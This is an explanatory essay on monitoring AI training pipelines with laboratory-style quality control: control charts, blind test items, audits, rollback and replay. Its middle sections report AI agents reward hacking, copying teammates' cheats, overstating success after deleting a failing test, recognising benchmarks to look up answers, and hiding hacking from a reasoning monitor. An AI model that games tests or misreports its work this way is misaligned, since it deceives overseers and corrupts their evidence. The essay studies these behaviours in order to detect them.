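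The flags are an imprecise measure of cheating because the auditing model can miss cases or raise false alarms. Some violations may also have been mistakes, which make a score just as misleading as deliberate cheating does. For example, one benchmark's test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, apparently by mistake.

Agents have since become better at this work. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version. It is unclear whether better agents cheat more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites studies that found more reward hacking in more capable models and another that found less.

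Whether a model hacks a task may depend more on the type of task than on the model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ran 17 models once on each of 38 tasks, without encouraging them to cheat. It counted 105 hacks in the 646 sessions, and every model hacked at least three tasks. The hacking rate was 30.5% on tasks that resembled a research pipeline and 2.9% on the others. In one of the pipeline tasks, the models built their own evaluations and graded themselves.

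A hidden test set can show how much of a score comes from a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks that each contained a shortcut. In one task, the rows belonged to groups, such as all the rows about one user, and each group had its own offset, which an agent could not predict from the other data. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a group's past values instead of learning to predict new ones. The hidden test contained only new groups, which had no past values to look up.

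Two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. In hacked runs of a classification task, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with half a point in the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Prasad and colleagues explicitly warned agents against such shortcuts in half of the runs, which lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, to 54%. In the other half, they asked only for a good public score, so one could argue that those agents did what they were told.

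### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

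| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

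The second row shows that agents can start cheating without an example. Vaid traced the cheating to the one sentence about acceptance. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. A developer might add the same sentence to a prompt just to explain how the pipeline works.

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Correct code always failed the faulty test, and these agents had seen code in the record that passed it. A reviewer therefore protects other agents better if it checks work before they can read it.

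Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

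Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary pipelines. But contagion of any strength makes audits less informative, because agents on the same team no longer fail independently. Suppose half of a pipeline's teams have an accepted cheat in their record and cheat 94% of the time, while the other half have only honest work in theirs and cheat 4% of the time. The correlation between two agents on the same team is then 0.81, and reading the work of 16 agents on one team gives about as much information about the whole pipeline as reading the work of 1.2 independently chosen agents. An auditor therefore learns more by reading one agent's work from each of many teams.

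### Reports of success and automated grades

Many pipelines rely on the agent's report that it has finished a task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, measured how often such reports are seriously misleading in real use. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. A judge model found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce.

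Differences in users, tasks and models could all contribute to that gap, so neither figure is a general rate. At 1.8%, a pipeline that runs 10,000 sessions a week would record about 180 seriously misleading reports as successes. That count includes only cases that either were blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, so the total with milder cases would be higher.

Automated tests are a stricter check than the agent's own report, but code can pass them and still be unacceptable. In March 2026, METR compared the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore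 divided the AI's merge rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the automated pass rates were still 24 percentage points higher than the merge rates (standard error 2.7).

The gap doesn't prove that the models had adapted to the tests. The tests don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, so some gap would exist anyway. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers. Adaptation would make the gap widen as scores improve. METR found some evidence that it did widen, because merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores. But the standard error was 5.5, and the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so maintainers may accept more of the code that current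 models write.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found more direct evidence of inflated scores. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Multilingual with the standard setup, but 82.0% with a stricter one that limited access to known fixes. Rogero reports that on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, an auditing model classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successes as retrieving a known solution. The public tracker MarginLab also uses SWE-bench Pro, so a higher score there could come from better coding or from better searching for known solutions.

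### Why laboratories disguise some of their test samples

People also behave differently when they know a sample is a test. In a *declared* proficiency test, the staff know which samples the organiser will score. Tkachenko and colleagues, who ran the lead-poisoning test described earlier, point out that a laboratory may measure such a sample several times and report the average, even though it measures routine samples only once. Averaging four independent measurements halves the random error, so the laboratory looks more precise than it usually is. They also mention anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to recalibrate instruments and retrain staff before a test.

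A *blind* sample avoids this because it looks like ordinary work. Its effect varies. A 1977 national study of American forensic laboratories found more errors on blind samples than on declared ones. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) found that the differences were mostly too small to matter clinically, but suggested occasional blind samples to discourage special care.

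The difficulty of the samples also matters. Error rates on a widely used declared test for firearms examiners are usually 1% or less. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the head of the company that sells the test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In 2023 the company sent out three bullets that were hard to distinguish from the reference bullet but came from a different gun. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of those comparisons, although they knew it was a test. A blind test with only easy samples would have missed this weakness.

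The Houston Forensic Science Center has run one of the few large blind quality control programmes since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) how staff in a separate quality division invent cases, prepare the evidence and submit it through the police property room. The requests carry the names of police officers who have agreed to this. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for blind cases to make up about 5% of each section's work.

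Making the cases look real was difficult. Analysts recognised some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, and others because the fingerprints were too good. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical measurements. The laboratory rewards a correct guess with a gift card and charges a dollar for a wrong one, then uses the analysts' reasons to improve the next cases. The reward also made staff more alert to possible tests.

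By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts had recognised 51 of the completed cases as tests, and in another 40 the examiners knew they were taking part in a check. The absence of failures in the remaining 810 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%.

But "satisfactory" was a lenient standard. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request for fingerprint processing, and the laboratory changed its procedure afterwards. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 firearms cases up to June 2021. Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite correct answer, and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The laboratory accepted these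 answers. Many were reasonable, because some of the evidence was deliberately poor, but the absence of errors is weak evidence of how often examiners can reach the right answer.

Supplies for the blind programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for toxicology samples. The laboratory also spent about $28,000 on declared tests from outside companies. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time employees. A declared test of the drug analysis alone would probably not have revealed the missed fingerprint request, because it would not have included the form.

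### When a model recognises a test

A model can also recognise a test. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, two of them successful. A correct answer found this way doesn't measure the skill the benchmark was designed to test. Rogero also reports an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting information about what users and an automated grader preferred. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training progressed.

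These cases show that recognition happens, but not how often it changes a model's behaviour in an ordinary pipeline. For quality control, the question is whether results on control items still predict results on real work. If a model recognises a fraction r of the control items,

measured failure rate = r × f_test + (1 − r) × f_work,

where f_test is its failure rate on items it recognises as tests and f_work is its rate on everything else. Suppose f_test is 2% and f_work is 10%. If the current version recognises 20% of the control items, the measured rate is 8.4%. If the next version recognises 60%, the rate drops to 5.2%. The control chart then shows a clear improvement, although real work fails as often as before.

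The developer can't observe r directly. A model that mentions the test in its written reasoning has evidently recognised it. But a model that doesn't mention the test may also have recognised it, because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, as Vaid notes.

A better check is to compare control items with live work of the same type. If experts find errors in 20 of 400 control items and 36 of 400 live ones, the difference is four percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. This would be reason to distrust the control set, but it wouldn't prove that the model recognizes control items, since the live items may be harder. The developer can also copy Houston's guessing game by asking a separate model to pick out the control items from a mixed batch. If it succeeds, the developer can use the reasons it gives to fix the control items. Failure doesn't rule out recognition,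 because the monitored model may detect something that the separate model missed.

### What each defence assumes

*Unpredictable audits* work best when the developer chooses the outputs at random after the model has produced them, so that nothing in an output can depend on whether someone will check it. If 1.8% of sessions contain a seriously misleading report, as in Zhang's public dataset, a random audit must cover 127 sessions for a 90% chance of including at least one such report. If the auditor recognises only half of these reports, the audit must cover 255 sessions for the same chance of catching one. Both numbers assume the sessions are independent, which they may not be when agents share a record. An audit also can't catch a mistake the auditor would make too.

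*Control items drawn from live work* are harder to recognise than specially written ones, so the developer can take the seeded items for checking a labeller from recent batches. The developer has to replace these items regularly, because the check assumes that they still resemble current work and that neither they nor their labels have entered the training data. Zhang avoided the problem of recognition altogether by studying sessions with real users, but these have no known correct answer, so the result depends on the judge that reads them.

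*Measures kept out of training* can show whether a rise in the training score is real. In the first example, the average score rose by 2.5 points but the experts' marks rose by only 1.25. The developer could ask experts to mark 100 solutions a week and chart the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs. If the difference has a standard deviation of one point across individual solutions, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 0.1. A CUSUM chart would then take about ten weeks to detect that the gap had widened by 0.1 points, and far less time if it had widened by 1.25.

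A hidden test works only if developers don't use it in any decision that shapes the model, including the choice between candidates. Suppose 20 candidate models are equally good, and the test scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is two points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A developer who picks the top-scoring model needs fresh tasks to measure how good that model is.

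The same applies to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Vaid cites an experiment in which such a monitor could detect reward hacking. When the researchers made its verdict part of the reward and optimised strongly, the agents kept hacking, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. A monitor that feeds into training therefore can't also provide independent evidence that the training worked.

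Organisers of public benchmarks can't keep their tests hidden, so they need other rules. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in the command line, now requires a full record of every successful run and gives no credit for solutions found on the internet. This works only if the records are complete and a person or program examines them carefully.

*Independent evaluators* help to the extent that their errors differ from those of the judge used in training. Let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors, and suppose both judges have the same error variance. When the pipeline selects solutions by the first judge's score, the second judge's score rises by

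(var(Q) + ρ × var(E)) / (var(Q) + var(E))

times as much. In the first example, with independent errors, the second judge would show a rise of 1.25 points, which is the true improvement. With a correlation of 0.5, it would show 1.9 points and so would confirm part of an improvement that didn't happen. With a correlation of 1, it would confirm all 2.5.

Judges from different model families may agree well enough on conspicuous cheating. Prasad and colleagues had a model from a third family re-judge their runs, and it classified 59.5% as reward hacking, close to the original 57.1%. They also found no significant sign that the original judges favoured agents from their own families. Subtler errors are more likely to escape every judge model, so developers most need human evaluators for those. Human evaluators need a baseline too, because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes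 that their own projects had once accepted.

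## What to do after an alarm

A team that checks 40 charts every hour, each with a 0.27% false-alarm rate per check, gets about 2.6 false alarms a day (40 × 24 × 0.0027). If a real fault occurs once a month, about one alarm in 80 is real. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that repeated alarms that require no action lead some teams to ignore their monitors or switch them off.

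### Spending a false-alarm budget

Suppose the team has time to investigate one false alarm a week. With limits at three standard deviations (SD), it can watch only two of its 40 charts. It can watch all 40 if it widens the limits to 3.8 SD, but detection then takes much longer.

A confirming test is a better use of the budget. When a result crosses the three-SD limit, the software immediately runs a second test and raises an alarm only if the new result is also more than 1.6 SD from the mean on the same side. A healthy process fails this second test about one time in 18, which cuts 18 false alarms a week to one. The table assumes independent, normally distributed results.

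| Method, on 40 hourly charts | False alarms a week | Average checks to detect a 1 SD shift | Average checks to detect a 2 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at 3 SD | 18 | 44 | 6.3 |
| Limits at 3.8 SD | 1 | about 380 | 27 |
| 3 SD, then a confirming check of the same size | 1 | 160 | 9.6 |
| 3 SD, then a confirming check four times as large | 1 | 67 | 6.4 |
| CUSUM with the threshold raised from 5 to 7.7 | 1 | 16 | 6 |

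The larger confirming check rarely runs, so it adds only about 1% to the total compute. However, it can miss a fault that comes and goes, and the CUSUM is still the best choice for a lasting shift.

The budget can vary from day to day. *Design of Cost-Effective QC Procedures for Clinical Chemistry Assays* suggests using rules with few false alarms while a method runs smoothly, and more sensitive rules when faults are likely. Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues applied this idea in a Barcelona hospital (*Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, 2025). Their "startup" rules had to detect at least 90% of important errors, and their "monitor" rules for the rest of the day had to reject no more than 5% of healthy runs. A pipeline could use startup rules after every new model version or prompt edit.

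### Re-running a control until it passes

Many teams respond to a failed check by running it again. If a real fault makes the check fail half the time, three tries will all fail only 12.5% of the time, so a team that accepts a pass on any of three tries lets the fault through 87.5% of the time. The chance that the fault gets through five batches in a row is 3% with one try per batch and 51% with three.

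The confirming test also rechecks a suspicious result, but against a tighter limit that the team set in advance. After a shift of two SD, a second check at the ordinary three-SD limit would confirm only 16% of true alarms, while a limit of 1.6 SD would confirm 66%.

*2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Sten Westgard, 2025) covers more than 1,280 responses from around the world. When a control fails, 75% of laboratories repeat it, up from 68% in 2021, and just over 5% keep repeating it until they get an acceptable result. The share that release results at least weekly despite a failed control has fallen from over 10% to 6.9%. The true rates could be higher, because respondents chose to take part and some may have been reluctant to admit to bad practice.

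A third of the laboratories have a failed control every day, but many of those failures must be false alarms. About half of the laboratories still use two-SD limits for every test. With two controls per test, a laboratory running 20 tests would expect nearly two false alarms each time it checks them all. Switching from two-SD limits to the full Westgard rules cuts false rejections from 9% to 3%, so Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* recommends changing the rule rather than repeating the control. It also points out that you can't tell from the record whether a repeat hid a real fault, because every series of repeats ends with a pass.

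Repeating the control measurement is sometimes reasonable. Lippi, in *On repeating out-of-control quality control measurements in medical laboratories*, would allow it only when there is a plausible temporary cause, either technical or outside the analysis. Westgard QC's *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today* describes a protocol in which the laboratory repeats the measurement once and rejects the run if both results are more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side.

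A pipeline can re-run a failed quality check until it passes, without anyone having decided to do so. Job schedulers often retry failed tasks automatically, which makes sense after a network error, but a scheduler that treats a bad score as a failure will retry the quality check too. The team should allow retries only for crashes and record every attempt.

If an investigation shows that the alarm was false, the result belongs in the baseline. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede et al., 2021) gives this advice for controls that return to normal although nobody has changed anything. Leaving out such results would gradually narrow the alarm limits and cause more false alarms.

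### Stopping release and dating the change

The first step after an alarm is to stop release. According to the State Hygienic Laboratory in Iowa, staff in an American laboratory can't report patients' results after a failed control until they have corrected the problem and documented the correction. For a training pipeline, stopping release means keeping new labels out of the training data and pausing any run that already uses recent labels.

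Next the team needs to know when the change began, since the alarm usually comes later. In the ten-morning example from the second section, the CUSUM alarmed on the ninth morning, but the cheaper model had been running since the first. The team can use the chart to estimate that the change began just after the running total was last zero, a method Emura and Ho (2016) trace back to Page, who invented the chart. In the example, this correctly gives the first morning.

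The estimate can be wrong in either direction. The total may have started to rise by chance before the fault, or a few lucky scores may have reset it to zero afterwards. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, notes that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the date that makes the observed scores most probable, when the shift is exactly the size the chart was designed for. For shifts of unknown size, Pignatiello and Samuel (2001) recommend calculating the maximum likelihood date separately. For a sudden shift in a normally distributed score, this is the last healthy check τ that maximises

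(T − τ) × (baseline mean − mean of checks τ + 1 to T)²,

where T is the check that raised the alarm. With scores in SD, the example gives 10.6 for a change on the first morning, 10.1 for the second and 8.2 for the fourth. The first morning wins, but the fourth is still about 30% as likely to have produced these scores, so a careful team would want a range of dates.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to calculate a range of dates for a change once any detector has raised an alarm. It also proves that if a detector will eventually raise a false alarm, no range of past dates can contain the true date 95% of the time in every case, because after a false alarm the change hasn't happened yet. The guarantee therefore covers only alarms that follow a real change.

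That method needs some knowledge of how healthy scores are distributed. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement with bets like those in the second section. If the change happened at check t, all results from t onwards come from the same process and are equally likely in any order. If it happened later, those results include some from before the change and some from after it, and their ranks show a pattern that a sceptic can bet on. The method rules out t as the changepoint if the sceptic wins enough. A second set of bets, which runs backwards through the results before t, rules out checks that come after the change.

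The team should hold all data from the earliest remaining date onward. If it wants to retrain on data from the new process, it should use only data from after the latest remaining date. In the version Saha and Ramdas tested, a bet can grow by at most 50% per result, so ruling out a date at the 95% level takes at least eight results. Scores for individual exercises therefore work much better than nine daily averages. The method assumes one sudden change, so it can't date a gradual decline.

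### Bracketing and the amount of data at risk

After an alarm, the hold should cover everything produced since the last good check, or since the estimated start of the change if that is earlier. The usual rule goes back only to the last good check, which may have missed the fault. QCNet, a laboratory supplier's website, separates unreliable results produced before the last acceptable control from those produced after it. If each check detects the fault half the time, the fault will have begun before the last passed check in half of all cases.

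*Bracketing* means releasing results only after the controls run before and after them have passed. It was easy when laboratories tested patients' samples in batches. Sten Westgard writes in *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* (2023) that most laboratories now release results continuously and may have too many to retest after a failure. Training labels can usually wait a day, so bracketing should be easier in a pipeline than in a hospital.

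The spacing of the checks determines how much data a fault can affect. If a pipeline produces r labels an hour, runs a check every s hours and detects the fault with probability d at each check, the average number of labels it produces between the start of the fault and the first failed check is

r × s × (1/d − 1/2).

On average, the fault begins halfway between two checks and takes 1/d checks to detect. A labeller that handles 100,000 solutions a week labels about 600 an hour.

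| Time between checks | Detection per check | Labels produced under the fault | Of these, released despite bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 50% | 21,600 | 10,800 |
| 24 hours | 90% | 8,800 | 880 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 2 hours | 90% | 730 | 70 |

Bracketing stops only half of the affected labels when the check is weak, but 90% when it is strong. More frequent checks reduce both numbers. They also leave less to retest, as *Measurement Uncertainty Impacts Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* points out. But 12 times as many checks produce 12 times as many false alarms unless the team widens the limits.

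Busy laboratories work at a similar scale. Anne Paxton describes one at the Mayo Clinic that analyses more than 600 samples an hour at peak times and runs controls every two hours for its high-volume tests, so up to about 1,200 samples can pass between checks. Costa-Pallaruelo's group spaced controls so that a laboratory would expect to release less than one unreliable result between them. By their calculation, a laboratory can run 250 to 333 samples between controls if the method has a sigma of 6 or more. *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* allows 1,000 samples at that sigma, but only 45 if sigma is below 4. These limits are evidently rough, but both studies require more care with less precise methods. The flawed control set in the third section had a sigma of 2.5.

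After repairing the fault, the team has to decide which held outputs to check. Medical laboratories sometimes skip this step. Surveyor Newsletter's *Quality Review, Labs* (2024) lists failed controls that staff fixed by recalibrating or replacing a reagent, without looking back at earlier patients' results. Other laboratories "walk back" by retesting the last ten samples and continuing to the previous ten only if they find a significant difference. Westgard calls this a rule of thumb, and it works badly for a fault that affects only some results. If one label in ten is wrong, ten labels in a row have a 35% chance of all being right, and retesting would stop there. Stored text doesn't spoil as blood does, so a pipeline can have the repaired judge re-score everything it held.

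### Replaying the pipeline one component at a time

To find the cause, the team can rerun stored inputs through the pipeline, swapping one component version at a time. Starting with the judge, the last component, takes the least compute because the team can rescore stored outputs instead of generating new ones. If the old judge reproduces the old scores and the new judge doesn't, the judge has changed. If both judges give the same scores, the team can restore the old filter, then the old generator, and see which change brings back the old result.

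Swapping one component at a time can miss a fault that needs two changes at once. With Target's recommendation judge, changing only the prompt lowered accuracy by four points and changing only the model from o3 to GPT-5 lowered it by three, but making both changes lowered it by 34. A team that started from the old system and tried each change separately would have explained only seven of the 34 points.

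Also starting from the broken system and undoing one change at a time would have revealed the problem, because undoing either change restores most of the accuracy. With five changed components, testing each one in both directions takes 12 runs, including one each for the old and new systems. Testing every combination would take 32.

Replay is possible only if the pipeline has kept the right records. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends logging inputs, outputs, system states and errors with synchronised times, so that researchers can reconstruct what an algorithm did. For the programming exercises, this means at least:

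- the full text of every prompt, the model version and host, the sampling settings and the random seeds
- the version of the code, including the part that extracts answers
- the exercises the filter rejected, as well as those it kept
- the judge's complete replies and every control result, including failed attempts
- which batches went into which training run.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical AI, links each incident report to version records and *hashes*, short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone edits it. Even with these records, a team can't generate new outputs for comparison from a model that its provider has retired, though it can still re-score the model's stored outputs.

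### What stopping cannot undo

Deleting a bad batch from the dataset doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to return to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, from before the first bad example and retrain from there. If bad data enters on day 12 of a 20-day run and goes unnoticed until the last day, the team has to repeat at least eight days of training.

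Often, no checkpoint saved during training is free of the bad data. Training programs usually shuffle their examples, so a bad batch that was in the dataset from the start is spread across the whole run, and the only clean copy of the model is the one from before training began. Holding a new batch for a day before mixing it in takes much less work than restarting the run.

The damage may also have spread if the faulty model labelled other data or the team used its scores to choose between candidates. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins. A record of which model produced which data shows how far the problem could have spread, but the team still has to decide separately whether to retrain each affected model.

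### What the Mayo Clinic learned

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 measurements and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four people took turns monitoring it, a month at a time. Whoever was on duty checked it on Mondays and Thursdays, which took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

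Of the 14 errors listed, 13 were mundane technical faults such as slow databases, expired certificates and an unannounced server reboot. The list is a convenience sample from emails, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

The other error was a real shift in the data. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The model didn't recognise the code, so the tests seemed to become gradually rarer. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old measurement. Retraining would have taught the model to work around the missing results, so Faust and colleagues recommend looking for faults in the incoming data before retraining.

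They also found that people disagreed about which shifts mattered. One person might ignore a 5% change that another considered urgent, so the team discussed such changes by email. The team prepared four kinds of message for the clinical staff: normal operation, a minor change to the layout, a possible loss of accuracy, and an instruction not to use the tool. Day-old scores triggered the message about accuracy, and a completely missing measurement triggered the instruction not to use the tool.

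The system's greatest weakness was that it never compared predictions with outcomes. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Instead, the team monitored the predicted probabilities and reported that they stayed mostly stable, with the mean rising by 0.005% a day, or about 3.7% over two years. If these are percentage points, the rise is not small for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. Even stable predictions would not have proved that the model was still accurate.

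Later recommendations deal more with organisation than with statistics. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) recommends a named reviewer with protected time, cover on at least five days a week, a backlog of no more than two weeks, and retraining within 30 days of drift crossing a threshold. Applying that deadline mechanically could have led to retraining on the troponin fault. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, but leaves the alarm thresholds and the frequency of checks to future work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

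### Automatic correction or a human decision

Software can stop a pipeline within seconds, and a mistaken stop does little harm. If a stop delays the pipeline by three hours and a bad batch requires 300 hours of retraining, stopping is worthwhile as long as more than 1% of alarms are real. With one false alarm a week and one real fault a month, nearly 20% of alarms are real.

Automatic correction is riskier. Suppose the judge's average score on the control set is 0.2 points too high, and the software subtracts 0.2 from the next day's scores. If the judge hasn't drifted, the 0.2 was only noise, and the next day's error is the new noise minus the old. Correcting this way after every check doubles the variance of the scores. Even after a real shift, a correction based on the control set can be wrong for live outputs. Any correction can also overshoot, as Roche's did with the gentamicin test.

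The Mayo team decided against a model that would retrain itself continuously. The software would have had to decide when to train, check that accuracy hadn't fallen and avoid learning from faults like the missing troponin code. It would also have needed a steady supply of correct outcomes, which the team didn't have. Returning to the last approved version is a safer automatic response because people have already tested that version, but it won't help if the fault lies in the data or the judge.

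A person should decide whether to restart the pipeline. If the software restarted it as soon as a control passed, it would in effect be re-running the control until it passed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends recording the findings and reasons behind such decisions, including decisions to suspend a system during an investigation. People can also be too eager to restart, just as some laboratories release results despite failed controls. It helps to have a written rule that forbids restarting until someone has either found and fixed the cause or signed a statement that a large independent check found nothing wrong.

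Sometimes a shift is real but nobody can explain it. The team may still have to restart the pipeline, because it can't stay idle for months. In that case, the team can use the more sensitive startup rules and keep the new batches separate, so that it can leave them out of the next training run if it later finds the cause. Once the team knows the cause, it can add a check for that particular symptom, as Anthropic did for stray Thai and Chinese characters.
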